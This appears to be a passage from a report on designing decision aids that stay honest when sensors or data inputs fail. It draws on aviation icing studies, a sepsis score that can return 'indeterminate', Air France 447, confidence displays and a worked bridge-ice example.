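The harm done by wrong advice depends partly on its form. A status display shows the situation and leaves the operator to decide how to respond, while a command display shows the operator what to do. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested both types with 27 commercial pilots, who each flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display showing where ice had formed, and nine had a command display showing how to respond.

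*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports that the aid's information was right 70% of the time, and that ice formed on the wings in eight approaches, on the tailplane (the small wing at the back) in eight, and nowhere in four. The location matters because a pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose, but from a tailplane stall by pulling back.

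With either display, pilots did better than unaided pilots when the information was accurate and worse when it was not. Pilots without an aid stalled in 30% of cases. Across the two displays, pilots with an aid stalled in 18% of cases when the information was accurate and 89% when it was inaccurate. Sarter and Schroeder found that inaccurate information was especially harmful when it came as a command and when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

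At these rates, an aid that is right 70% of the time would give an overall stall rate of 0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%, or about 39%, compared with 30% for unaided pilots. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the unaided rate. These estimates are rough because they assume that the rates apply equally to every approach, and the break-even point would differ between the two displays. But an aid that is usually right can still be worse than none, and an input failure could reduce a good aid's reliability below the break-even point.

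An aid that has lost an input could therefore stop giving commands and describe what its remaining inputs show. The bridge aid would replace "Close the bridge" with "Deck looks wet or icy; road temperature unknown." Sarter and Schroeder didn't test a display that switches between the two, and people used to commands might find the change confusing. Bragg and colleagues also see a case for commands when a pilot has to respond at once, as in a stall, even if the commands sometimes lead to a wrong action. A bridge officer usually has time to think, so a description is the safer choice.

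### Vague warnings for drivers in fog

A driving-simulator experiment suggests that designers can waste useful information if they try to prevent wrong advice by having the aid give advice only when its data are good. In *Feeling Uncertain*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Driessen (2019) gave 14 drivers a belt with 16 small vibrating motors. The belt buzzed on the side from which another vehicle was approaching, starting when the time to collision was nine seconds and getting stronger as it shortened.

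The drivers could see only about 33 metres through the fog and had instructions to drive at 120 km/h where possible. In a tunnel, the simulated sensors could detect vehicles farther away but could not identify which of two lanes they were in. One version of the belt gave no signal until the sensors could identify the lane, at 33 metres. The other gave an early, vague signal, a vibration that swept back and forth across the directions of both lanes. On an open road in the same fog, the sensors could identify the lane at any distance.

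Driessen measured how close drivers came to hitting slower cars ahead:

| What the belt signalled | Average minimum time to collision |
|---|---|
| Nothing until the lane was certain | 1.24 seconds |
| A vague signal first, then the exact lane | 2.59 seconds |
| The exact lane from the start | 3.9 seconds |

The early signal worked because it gave drivers more time. A car at 120 km/h gains about 11 metres a second on one at 80 km/h, so it covers the last 33 metres in three seconds. A signal given nine seconds before it would reach the slower car comes when that car is still 100 metres ahead. A driver can start slowing down without knowing which lane the slower car is in.

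This doesn't contradict the icing experiment, because the vague signals were never false; each announced a real vehicle and left out only its lane. Driessen's result supports giving less precise information when the data are poor, but it doesn't support guessing. However, the drivers were students or employees, and the experimenter had told them in advance when the sensors would be less certain. One driver said that such a belt would probably tempt them to drive faster, which could offset the added safety.

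Drivers found the vague signal less useful when they could see for themselves. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated its usefulness at 0.16 in light rain with a clear view, compared with 1.37 in the foggy tunnel. Driessen warns against having the system switch the signal off whenever it detects that the driver has a good view, because the driver couldn't tell whether no signal meant that no car was coming or that the system had turned it off.

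### A sepsis score that can answer "indeterminate"

Designers of hospital software face the same choice when a patient's record has gaps. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software that warns of it. Most such programs always produce a score. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a program that can return "indeterminate" instead.

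COMPOSER first turns a patient's test results, vital signs and the timing of the measurements into a short list of numbers. It then uses a method called conformal prediction to compare that list with two stored collections, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. In its usual form, this method measures how unusual the new case is and calculates what share of the stored cases are at least as unusual. If the share is below a set limit, such as 5%, the case is treated as not belonging to that collection. A patient who fits neither collection gets "indeterminate". For anyone else, a second network calculates the risk of sepsis.

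A patient can look unfamiliar to the aid because tests are missing, because someone made a typing error, or because similar patients were rare in the training data. The label "unfamiliar" therefore doesn't always mean the input failed, and on its own it doesn't show a nurse which problem to fix.

The developers trained and tested COMPOSER on the records of 515,720 patients from two US health systems. It made over six million predictions and returned "indeterminate" about 20% of the time for patients without sepsis and 8% of the time for those with it. Typically, about 1% of patients with sepsis got only "indeterminate" results during the period when a warning would have counted.

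In intensive care at a hospital that had supplied no training data, COMPOSER gave 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 from a simpler neural network. For 20 patients, that is just under one false alarm an hour instead of about six. The share of alarms that were correct was about the same, at 24% for COMPOSER and 23% for the simpler network.

Shashikumar and colleagues credit the "indeterminate" label with the fall in false alarms. But the simpler network also lacked COMPOSER's method of handling missing data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the label's effect. The test used past records, so no doctor or nurse had to decide what to do with an "indeterminate" patient.

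The "indeterminate" label could keep staff from being dangerously reassured by a low score. A patient with few test results and no obvious signs of sepsis may score low merely because so much data is missing. Yet Shashikumar and colleagues write that it is "not readily obvious" how staff should treat "indeterminate" differently from low risk. They suggest dividing these cases by how much data is missing and whether the underlying score is high or low. That could lead to an instruction, such as ordering another blood test, which would help a nurse more than the label alone.

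In these records, the label was also some evidence against sepsis, because it was 2.5 times as common without sepsis as with it. This ratio depends on how the developers built the two collections, and staff would have no way to guess it.

Two emergency departments in San Diego later began using COMPOSER, which sent alerts to nurses. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared the 705 days before they began using it with the 145 days after, covering 6,217 patients with sepsis. In the later period, 9.5% of these patients died in hospital, about 17% below the 11.4% predicted by a statistical model based on the earlier period.

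That result is encouraging for the whole system, but it doesn't show whether the "indeterminate" label helped, because the nurses also had a new alert and a new routine for calling a doctor. The study had no comparison group from the same months, and deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. If an "indeterminate" answer produces no alert, a nurse sees the same screen as for a low-risk patient.

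An aid can also look for more evidence before withholding a recommendation. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later system that still rejects unfamiliar data, but uses a language model when COMPOSER's score falls in a range where its warnings are seldom right. The model evaluates 19 possible diagnoses, including conditions that resemble sepsis. A single "indeterminate" label would hide this distinction between a doubtful score and an unfamiliar patient.

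### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measured the A330's airspeed, and the autopilot had disconnected. BEA found many causes, including gaps in the pilots' training and a breakdown in their teamwork. Two features of the cockpit also show what can go wrong when advice stops because its inputs become invalid and restarts when they become valid again.

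The first was the flight director, which shows the pilot how to pitch and bank the aircraft with two green bars. It needs at least two of the three sources of air data to be valid. When fewer than two were valid, the bars disappeared, but the flight director stayed switched on. The bars came back by themselves about a second after the data became valid again, whereas the autopilot would have stayed off until a pilot pressed a button.

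The bars vanished at 2:10:08 and returned four times in the next 40 seconds. At first they were still set to hold the cruising altitude. When they returned at 2:10:26, the target was a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, roughly the rate at which the aircraft was already climbing. From 2:10:42 the target was 1,400 feet a minute. Only the mode labels on the display showed these changes, and neither pilot read them out.

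Four seconds after the last of these returns, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot needed to lower the nose, but the bars showed a command to raise it slightly. Two air-data sources were working again by then, so the calculation had valid inputs, but its target was wrong for the situation and the crew hadn't chosen it.

BEA concluded that the flight director bars seemed more credible because they disappeared and returned, which could lead a pilot to assume that they appeared only when they were valid. It thought the bars had probably influenced the pilot flying, but could not be sure that he followed them. Crews were supposed to switch the flight director off as part of the procedure for unreliable airspeed, but this crew never began the procedure. BEA recommended reviewing whether pilots should have to switch the bars back on themselves, and recommended that the bars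 either disappear or give a suitable command during a stall warning.

If the aid asks for confirmation before resuming, a busy operator may leave it switched off when it would be useful, and an input that keeps dropping out would trigger repeated requests. On the bridge, this would be a small burden if the aid waited for ten minutes of steady readings before asking.

The stall warning had the opposite fault, because it stopped while the danger remained. It depends on sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, and these sensors work properly only if the air is moving fast enough. When all three measured airspeeds fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle measurements as invalid and the warning stopped. The designers had a good reason for this rule, since it was meant to prevent false warnings.

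On flight 447 the stall warning sounded for 54 seconds and then stopped because the measured speeds had become invalid. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, which was the right response to the stall, the angle of attack decreased, the readings became valid and the warning started again. On at least two occasions he then pulled the nose up, which silenced the warning but made the stall worse.

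BEA thought it was already too late to recover by then, so the warning's silence probably didn't change the outcome. But it may have made the situation much harder to understand for the captain, who had just returned from his rest. BEA recommended a review of how the warning works at very low measured speeds.

The underlying problem is that the system had three states to report and only two ways to report them:

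| What the sensors show | What the crew heard | What a clearer design could do |
|---|---|---|
| Valid data, no stall | Nothing | Stay silent |
| Valid data, stall | "Stall, stall" | Give the same warning |
| Invalid data | Nothing | Show "Stall warning unavailable", or continue a warning that had already begun |

Operators must be able to tell silence caused by invalid data from an all-clear. A warning in progress should end only when valid data show that the danger has passed, or when the operator has confirmed this by other means. This rule needs exceptions, because an aircraft also slows below 60 knots after landing. The warning would need another signal, such as weight on the wheels, to keep it from sounding on the runway. A written message might not have been enough for this crew, since another alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began.

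### Choosing for the bridge aid

For each failure, the designer of the bridge aid can first check whether any plausible value of the lost input would change the advice. If none would, the aid can give its recommendation as usual. Otherwise, the designer can look for an estimate accurate enough to determine the advice, and then for a simpler rule that works without the input. If neither exists, the aid should withhold its recommendation but still show the information it has. A confidence figure could accompany the recommendation in the first three cases, but it can't replace a clear statement that advice is unavailable.

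A real road authority would set the temperatures and times below from its own records.

| Situation | Choice | What the officer sees | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar missing; road at 8 °C | Continue with a mark | "No ice expected. Radar missing, no effect at this temperature" | The road cools and the message is no longer true |
| Probe silent; weather station suggests 6 °C | Continue on a filled-in value | "No ice expected, based on estimate ≈ 6 °C (4 to 8) from weather station. Estimate expires 03:00" | The estimate gets worse but looks the same |
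| Snow covers the camera; probe and radar working | Fallback mode | "Basic mode: warning only on cold road plus rain or snow. Deck not visible. Expect more false warnings" | The officer expects the normal service |
| Probe silent; station suggests 1 °C; camera shows a shiny deck | Withhold the recommendation, describe the situation | "No recommendation. Deck wet or icy, road temperature uncertain. Send patrol" | The officer waits for the aid to decide |
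| Probe and camera both lost on a cold night | Withhold | "Ice advice unavailable since 02:10. This is not an all-clear. Send patrol" | The officer takes the lack of a warning as safe |
| Probe fails during an ice warning | Keep the warning, with a mark | "Ice warning from 01:35 still in force. Probe lost at 01:50" | The warning outlasts the ice and the officer starts to ignore it |
| Probe returns after an hour | Withhold until the officer confirms | "Probe steady for 10 min, road now −1 °C. Resume advice?" | The officer forgets to switch the advice back on |

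## Showing how far a recommendation depends on doubtful inputs

When the bridge probe stops sending data, dashes in the temperature field show the duty officer that a reading is missing, but not whether it would have changed the aid's advice. The dashes look the same on a dry night, when the road temperature makes no difference, and on a wet night, when it may determine whether the bridge should close.

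An aid can show how far its recommendation depends on doubtful inputs by listing those inputs beside the recommendation, repeating its calculation with each plausible value of a missing input, or displaying its confidence level and how that level has changed. Repeating the calculation is most useful to the operator but takes the most design work.

### Listing the affected inputs beside the recommendation

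The list can be a single line under the advice: "No ice expected. Based on camera (live) and radar (4 min old). Road temperature not used: no data since 01:40." The officer can see from this that the aid left the temperature out rather than filling in a value.

People seem to use reliability information better when it is part of the advice than when it is elsewhere on the screen. Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, describes an experiment by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) with an aid that helps soldiers tell friendly troops from unknown people. The display showed the aid's current reliability either inside the symbol that identified the person or in a separate symbol. Participants matched their use of the aid to its reliability better when one symbol showed both the identification and the reliability.

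The list also has to cover every condition that matters. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) studied a task in which users looked for a target in an aerial image. Before each search, they could take an instant hint from an automated aid, which was right 70% of the time, or ask a human helper, who took five seconds but was always right. The aid's hint was wrong whenever its data were more than 24 hours old or came from only one sensor. The display showed the age of the data, the number of sensors, or both.

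Lebiere and colleagues ran the task with simulated users, based on a model of human memory that had closely matched the choices of 16 people:

| What the display showed | How often the aid was right when users chose it | How often the aid was wrong when users turned it down |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the data | 77% | 48% |
| Number of sensors | 79% | 48% |
| Both | 82% | 81% |

When the display showed only one item, the simulated users couldn't always tell good hints from bad ones, since fresh data might still have come from a single sensor. About half the hints they rejected were right. In this task, the age of the data and the number of sensors fully determined whether the aid was right, which is seldom true of real inputs.

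Telling operators which inputs still work may keep them from doubting the rest when one fails. In an experiment by Keller and Rice (2010), 36 people monitored two gauges, each with its own automated aid. One aid was always right. When the other was less reliable, people still did about equally well on both gauges, which suggests that they trusted the two aids as one system. The aids used the same voice and sat side by side, which may have encouraged this. A later experiment with eight gauges found a weaker effect, but one unreliable aid still affected how people used the seven perfect ones.

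Showing the status of each sensor can also help people act. Kunze describes a simulator study by Large and colleagues (2019) in which drivers of an automated car commuted for five days. One group had a screen showing each sensor's status in green, amber or red. In an emergency on the fourth day, those drivers were quicker to look at the road and put a hand on the wheel. The other group had no status display, so the result doesn't show whether naming the sensors worked better than a general warning would have.

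More detail also takes more effort to read, and Kunze's own experiments suggest that designers should monitor drivers' workload when a display reports on separate functions. The bridge aid's list is short because the aid has only three inputs. An aid with 200 inputs would need a way to test which ones matter to the current advice, so that it could list only those.

### Rerunning the aid over plausible values

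Repeating the calculation with plausible values shows whether a missing input matters and, if it does, at what value the advice changes.

Suppose the probe has failed on a night when the deck is wet and the radar shows snow. The weather station beside the bridge suggests a road temperature of −0.5 °C. The road authority's records show that, on nights when the probe failed, the station was usually within 2.5 °C of the true figure. The road is therefore probably between −3 and +2 °C. The aid runs its calculation across that range:

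| Road temperature tried | Advice |
|---|---|
| −3 °C | Ice warning |
| −2 °C | Ice warning |
| −1 °C | Ice warning |
| 0 °C | Ice warning |
| +1 °C | No warning |
| +2 °C | No warning |

The advice changes somewhere between 0 and +1 °C. The aid tries values in smaller steps and finds that it warns at 0 °C or below and gives no warning above that. The display can then name the deciding value:

"The advice depends on road temperature, with an ice warning at 0 °C or below and no warning above that. The probe has been silent since 01:40, and the road is probably between −3 and +2 °C. A manual reading is needed."

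The officer now has a question that a patrol can answer with a handheld thermometer. If the thermometer is accurate to half a degree, a reading of +1.5 °C is enough to answer it for now, but a reading of +0.2 °C is not. The answer goes out of date as the road cools, so the display should show when to take another reading.

On a colder night with the same wet deck, the road temperature estimated from the station might be −5 °C, with a likely range of −7.5 to −2.5 °C. Every value in that range produces a warning, so the display can keep the warning and add "No probe data since 01:40. Warning applies at any likely road temperature." Measuring the road would not change the decision, so the officer can send the patrol to put out the barriers instead.

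The test is reliable only if the range of values is well chosen. If the designer bases the range on ordinary nights and probes tend to fail on unusual ones, the true temperature may lie outside it, and a message that the advice is unaffected could be false. The range should also fit the other inputs. If the camera shows frost on the deck, for example, there is no point in trying a road temperature of 12 °C.

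Testing only the two ends of the range isn't always enough. A simple rule based on temperature changes its advice only once, but a machine-learning model may warn at −2 °C and not at −12 °C because very cold air in its training data was usually dry. With a range from −12 to +2 °C, neither end would trigger a warning, and the aid would miss the dangerous values in between.

When several inputs fail at once, the aid has to vary them together. For example, a simpler aid might warn when it finds at least two of three signs of ice: a cold road, snow on the radar and a shiny deck. The camera shows a dull deck, but the probe and radar have failed, and the software has filled in "mild" and "dry". If the aid changes only the temperature or only the radar reading, it finds one sign of ice and gives no warning. Those tests would suggest that neither failure matters, although a cold road and falling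 snow together should produce a warning.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of missing inputs. Trying five values for each of three missing inputs requires 125 runs, which a computer can finish almost at once. Ten missing inputs would require nearly ten million runs, so the designer would have to try a sample of combinations and might overlook one that changes the advice.

The aid runs this test only after it detects a failure, so the test does not protect against a loose probe that sends believable readings. It could help to also show, even when every input seems to be working, how wrong a reading would have to be to change the advice, for example "No ice expected. Would change if the road were 1 °C colder." An officer who knows that loose probes read about 2 °C too warm would then have good reason to check the road.

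### McGuirl and Sarter's confidence display

When an aid has too many inputs to list or vary, a single confidence figure can summarise them. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, gives the example of a satnav that rates its advice by how many satellites it is receiving, how strong their signals are and how old its maps are.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested such a display. Sarter's earlier experiment had found that pilots whose icing aid was wrong stalled far more often than pilots with no aid. Knowing that an aid is right 70% of the time doesn't solve this problem, because a pilot still can't tell whether it is right on the current approach.

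In the new experiment, 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. An aid based on a neural network helped them detect and deal with ice. Fifteen of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, which Price gives as 70%. The other 15 also had a line graph of the aid's confidence, showing its current level and recent trend. According to Price, the graph covered the previous four approaches.

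Pilots with the graph had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Price adds that pilots without the graph made twice as many errors and more often followed the aid when it was wrong, especially under a heavy workload. Those with the graph were better at rejecting bad advice after checking other information. They might also have rejected some good advice, but the drop in stalls suggests that the display's benefits outweighed any such mistakes.

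The gain can come from knowing when to reject the aid's advice. Suppose an aid chooses between two responses on 30 approaches and is right on 21, or 70%. It is right on 18 of the 20 approaches where its confidence is high, and on three of the ten where its confidence is low. A pilot who always follows the aid responds correctly 21 times, but one who chooses the other response whenever the aid's confidence is low responds correctly 25 times.

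That gain depends on the confidence figure being accurate. Price reports that McGuirl and Sarter defined system confidence as "an accurate system-generated prediction of its own accuracy", so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the figure is wrong. The graph also combined current confidence with its history, so the comparison doesn't show which helped.

It is also unclear how much attention the graph took. The pilots also had to watch for an equipment failure, which happened once per session, and every pilot in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the graph added no burden. Price objects that the measure can't show a difference between the groups when everyone misses every failure.

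A confidence graph has another drawback when an input fails. A fall from 90% to 60% over an hour warns the officer early that something is getting worse, but it doesn't show whether to measure the road or clean the camera. A label at the drop, such as "radar lost 01:15", would make the graph more useful.

### Later tests of confidence displays

People respond to an aid's confidence, but that doesn't always lead them to the best decision. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each. An aid then correctly gave the chance of an enemy target as 75%, 50% or 25%. When the images were clear, the students reported a target 77%, 52% and 34% of the time, so their answers followed the aid's confidence closely.

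The students also reported targets that weren't there. At 75% confidence, they did so on 63% of the clear images without a target, compared with 36% when they had no aid. Some increase makes sense, because a target was more likely. But the averages that Spain and Bliss report imply that the students were right only about 70% of the time at this confidence level, while always answering "target" without looking at the images would have been right 75% of the time. People who accept advice in proportion to its stated confidence can appear to have well-calibrated trust and still make worse decisions than they would by following a simple rule.

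The aid's reputation also mattered. Students who had read that the aid was highly advanced reported a target on about 20 of 24 trials with blurred images and 75% confidence, compared with about 18 for those who had read that it was obsolete. An officer who has heard that the bridge aid is excellent may likewise give too little weight to a warning about its inputs.

Price found no benefit from showing an aid's confidence. Participants chose prescription drug plans with help from an aid that either showed its confidence in one of several forms, including a face with changing expressions, or did not show it. The displays did not change how much people said they trusted the aid or whether they followed it, and they did not improve decisions. Participants learned the outcome after each choice, and Price suspects that they may have judged the aid by its results instead of its stated confidence.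 Comparing plans was also hard, so they may have had little attention left for the displays. Price recommends testing any confidence display against no display before paying to build it.

The results may differ from those of the icing experiment partly because the tasks differ. A pilot who doubts the aid can try the other response and feel how the aircraft reacts, while someone who doubts advice about a drug plan has to work through the plans again. If ease of checking explains the difference, a low confidence figure will help the bridge officer more when a patrol is available to check the road.

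Driving studies have found both benefits and drawbacks to showing drivers an automated car's uncertainty. Kunze describes an experiment by Helldin and colleagues (2013) in which a row of bars showed seven levels of uncertainty. Drivers who saw the bars spent more time looking away from the road, yet took over faster when they had to. In Kunze's own simulator experiments, drivers' trust matched the system's performance more closely when the instrument panel displayed uncertainty visually, but they made more monitoring glances and reported more effort. A display that drivers could notice without looking straight at it reduced the glances and kept the benefits.

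Recent work suggests that the form of the display can matter most when the aid is wrong. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*) ran experiments in 2025 in which 104 people answered customers' emails by choosing among eight prepared replies. An aid ranked the replies and showed its confidence in each as either a decimal number or a traffic light. For two of the ten emails, its first choice was wrong and its second was right.

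| Aid's confidence in its wrong first choice and the right second choice | Traffic lights shown | Correct with numbers | Correct with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 51 of 53 | 43 of 51 |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 35 of 53 | 45 of 51 |

Markus and colleagues suggest that the red light steered people away from the correct answer to one email, while two yellow lights made the choices look equally good for the other. When confidence was shown as numbers, one reply always had the highest score. These were only two emails, and they may have differed in difficulty. The display also made a significant difference on another email, but they could not explain why. The two groups reported similar workloads. Both saw confidence information, so the study doesn't show whether either display was better than none.

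For the bridge aid, the traffic-light result is a reason not to mark an option red just because it is less likely. If "ice" and "no ice" are almost equally likely, the screen should make that obvious so that the officer checks the road before choosing.

### Why confidence can stay high when an input is wrong

An aid computes its confidence from the same inputs as its advice, so a false reading can distort both. Suppose that on a wet night the bridge aid calculates the chance of ice as 1/(1 + *e*^(2*T*)), where *T* is the road temperature in degrees Celsius:

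| Temperature the aid receives | Chance of ice it calculates |
|---|---|
| −1 °C | 88% |
| 0 °C | 50% |
| +1 °C | 12% |
| +3 °C | 0.2% |

If the road is at −1 °C, the aid should give an 88% chance of ice. If a loose probe reads +1 °C instead, the aid gives an 88% chance of no ice. If the probe is stuck at +3 °C, that chance rises to more than 99%. The larger error produces higher confidence because it moves the reading farther from the temperature at which the advice changes.

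Filling in a missing value can have the same effect. If the software puts in a winter average of +3 °C and treats it as a measurement, the aid will again calculate a chance of ice close to zero. A better method is to calculate the chance of ice for every plausible temperature and average the results. If all temperatures from −3 to +2 °C are equally likely, the average chance of ice is about 60%.

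Many image classifiers divide 100% among a fixed set of labels, such as "ice", "wet" and "dry", with no option for "none of these". A picture smeared with road salt may be unlike anything in the training data, but the classifier still ranks one of the three labels first, sometimes with a high score.

Low confidence can also mislead operators. Price points out that an aid with incomplete data may report low confidence even though its advice is no worse. An operator who ignores the aid whenever its confidence drops would then miss good advice.

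An aid's performance can drop without any change in the display. Lebiere and colleagues tested this with simulated users in the aerial search task, making the aid fail on about 7% more of the trials but leaving the age of the data and the number of sensors unchanged. Users who saw both items turned to the human helper on 27% of trials, up from 19%. Nothing on the screen distinguished the new failures from good hints, so the share of refusals that were justified fell by about ten percentage points.

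Designers should therefore check confidence separately for each condition of the inputs. They can collect past cases in which they know the right answer, including some with real input failures, and create more by deleting readings, freezing them or blurring images. Then they compare the aid's stated confidence with how often it was right. These invented results are for 1,000 occasions on which the bridge aid was 90% confident:

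| Condition of the inputs | Occasions | Advice correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All working | 900 | 828 | 92% |
| Road temperature stale | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| Camera partly covered | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

Overall, the aid's confidence matched its accuracy: it was 90% confident, and 90% of its advice was correct. When the temperature was stale, however, only 70% was correct. The designer could change the display to show 70% in that condition. Because this estimate comes from only 60 cases, the long-run figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 82%, so "about 70%" would be less misleading than "70.0%".

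The correction works only if the aid correctly detects which condition it is in. Nights with undetected failures count towards the "all working" row, so the figure the officer sees is slightly too low when everything is working and far too high when a failure has gone undetected.

### What the FDA asks of clinical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as medical devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026, version of 29 January) explains which programs for health professionals fall outside device regulation. These programs must meet four criteria, including that the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendations and doesn't have to rely mainly on them.

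The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the required inputs, how to obtain them and what quality they must have. It also recommends that the output show what is known and unknown about the individual patient, for example any "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values". The guidance is not binding, and developers can use another approach if it still lets health professionals review the basis for the advice.

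The FDA illustrates the level of detail it has in mind with a program that lists treatments for kidney failure and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the patient's record. The program lists the affected inputs, but a doctor would still have to work out whether the missing information matters.

In the other example, a program suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease, based on their age and daily step count. It identifies limitations that could affect the analysis or the recommendation, such as the number of days without step data or large variation from day to day. That comes closer to showing how far the recommendation depends on doubtful data, though the FDA doesn't ask the program to repeat its calculation with other values. A developer could have it try a low and a high step count for the missing days and mark any suggestion that changed.

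The FDA also warns against overloading the professional. It recommends giving priority to the information that matters most to the decision and making further detail available as appropriate. A program that listed every blank field in a patient's record could make the one important missing test hard to notice.

This route is not available to software for urgent decisions, because the FDA thinks professionals are unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The agency adds that people are more likely to over-rely on automated suggestions when they have to act quickly. Software that raises a sepsis alarm therefore remains a medical device, even if it fully discloses its missing inputs.

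## How much an input warning should change an operator's trust

When the screen shows that the bridge probe has failed, the duty officer must decide how much less to trust the aid. The answer follows from the aid's error rates and depends on whether the aid has issued a warning.

### The chance of ice after a warning and after silence

Out of 1,000 nights, 100 are icy. When every input is working, the bridge aid warns on 90 of the icy nights and on 90 of the 900 ice-free nights, so half its warnings are right. It gives no warning on the other 820 nights, and ice forms on 10 of them, or 1.2%.

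Suppose the aid loses its probe and then detects ice on only 60% of icy nights, while its rate of false warnings stays at 10%. Or suppose the probe works but wet snow on the camera looks like ice, so the aid gives false warnings on 30% of ice-free nights and detects as much real ice as before.

| Condition | Warnings on 100 icy nights | Warnings on 900 ice-free nights | Chance of ice after a warning | Chance of ice after silence |
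|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs working | 90 | 90 | 50% | 1.2% |
| Probe lost | 60 | 90 | 40% | 4.7% |
| Camera covered | 90 | 270 | 25% | 1.6% |

These percentages follow from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply to odds. Before the aid gives any advice, the odds of ice are 1 to 9. The officer divides the share of icy nights on which the aid gives the observed output by the share of ice-free nights on which it does, then multiplies the odds by the result. If the aid is silent with everything working, the result is 10% ÷ 90%, or 1/9, and the odds become 1 to 81. If it is silent without the probe, the result is 40% ÷ 90%, or 4/9, and the odds become 4 to 81.

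Losing the probe therefore makes ice about four times as likely when the aid is silent, but makes a warning only slightly less likely to be right. Covering the camera halves the chance that a warning is right and hardly changes the chance of ice when the aid is silent. In Meyer's terms, the officer should respond to the lost probe mainly by relying less on the aid's silence, and to the covered camera mainly by complying less with its warnings.

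A single reliability figure would not show this difference. The aid is right on 90% of nights when everything works, 87% without the probe and 72% with the camera covered. An officer who saw only those figures would dismiss the lost probe and worry about the camera, although losing the probe leaves four times as many icy nights without a warning.

### When the change affects the decision

Whether a 4.7% chance of ice is too high depends on how bad each mistake would be. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) gave participants a choice much like the duty officer's. Participants received a forecast of the overnight low and advice from a decision aid, then chose whether to salt a town's roads or risk leaving them untreated.

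Suppose closing the bridge for one night causes a loss of 1 unit, whether or not ice forms, and leaving it open causes a loss of 25 units if ice forms. If the chance of ice is *p*, the average loss from leaving the bridge open is 25*p*. Closing causes a smaller loss when 25*p* is more than 1, so the threshold for closing is a 1/25, or 4%, chance of ice.

All three figures for a warning are far above 4%, so the officer should close the bridge after any warning, even with snow on the camera. When the aid is silent, the officer should leave the bridge open if everything is working (1.2%) or if only the camera is covered (1.6%), and close it if the probe is lost (4.7%). So the only fault that changes the decision is a lost probe when the aid is silent.

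The same conclusion holds if leaving an icy bridge open costs anywhere from about 22 to 63 times as much as closing it. If it cost only three times as much, the threshold for closing would be 33%. The covered camera would then be the fault that mattered, because a warning with a 25% chance of being right would no longer justify closing the bridge.

The officer doesn't need an exact detection rate either. With false warnings at 10%, the chance of ice on a night without a warning rises above 4% once detection falls below about 66%, so the road authority only has to know whether a fault takes detection below that figure. At the 4% threshold, no number of false warnings could justify ignoring a warning, because even if the aid warned on every ice-free night, 9% of its warnings would be right.

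These figures start from the average night, but an officer usually has a forecast. If the forecast comes from outside the aid and the aid's error rates are the same in all weathers, the calculation can start from tonight's chance of ice:

| Chance of ice from the forecast | After silence, all working | After silence, probe lost | Does losing the probe change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.9% | No, leave open either way |
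| 10% | 1.2% | 4.7% | Yes |
| 30% | 4.5% | 16% | No, close either way |

On a mild night the lost probe is a nuisance indication, and on a very cold one the officer should close the bridge even if the aid is working perfectly. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) makes the same point about forecasts for a school that should close when six inches of snow fall. A forecast that is two inches too low matters when four inches are forecast and six fall, but not when three are forecast and five fall, because five inches is still too little to close the school.

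The message about the probe may be false. With the detector described earlier, 68% of flags were true. If the aid discards every flagged reading, a false flag makes no difference, because the aid works without the probe either way. The chance of ice is then 4.7% when the aid is silent. But suppose the aid keeps using flagged readings, and detects 60% of icy nights when the flag is true and 90% when it is false. The chance of ice when the aid is silent after a flag is then 3.6%, just under the threshold. The officer therefore needs to know whether the aid discards flagged readings or keeps using them.

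### When faults and danger go together

So far the faults have been equally common on icy and ice-free nights. Real faults are often more common on icy nights, because water can freeze in a probe's connector and falling snow covers cameras. A fault of this kind is itself evidence of ice.

Suppose the probe drops out on 10% of icy nights and 5% of ice-free ones. In 10,000 nights, 1,000 of them icy, it drops out on 100 icy nights and 450 ice-free ones. So when the probe drops out, the chance of ice is 18% (100 in 550) rather than 10%, before the aid gives any advice. Without its probe, the aid misses 40 of the 100 icy nights and is correctly silent on 405 of the 450 ice-free ones, so if it is silent, the chance of ice is 9% (40 in 445).

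| Fault | How common on icy nights | Chance of ice after a warning | Chance of ice after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe lost | As common as on other nights | 40% | 4.7% |
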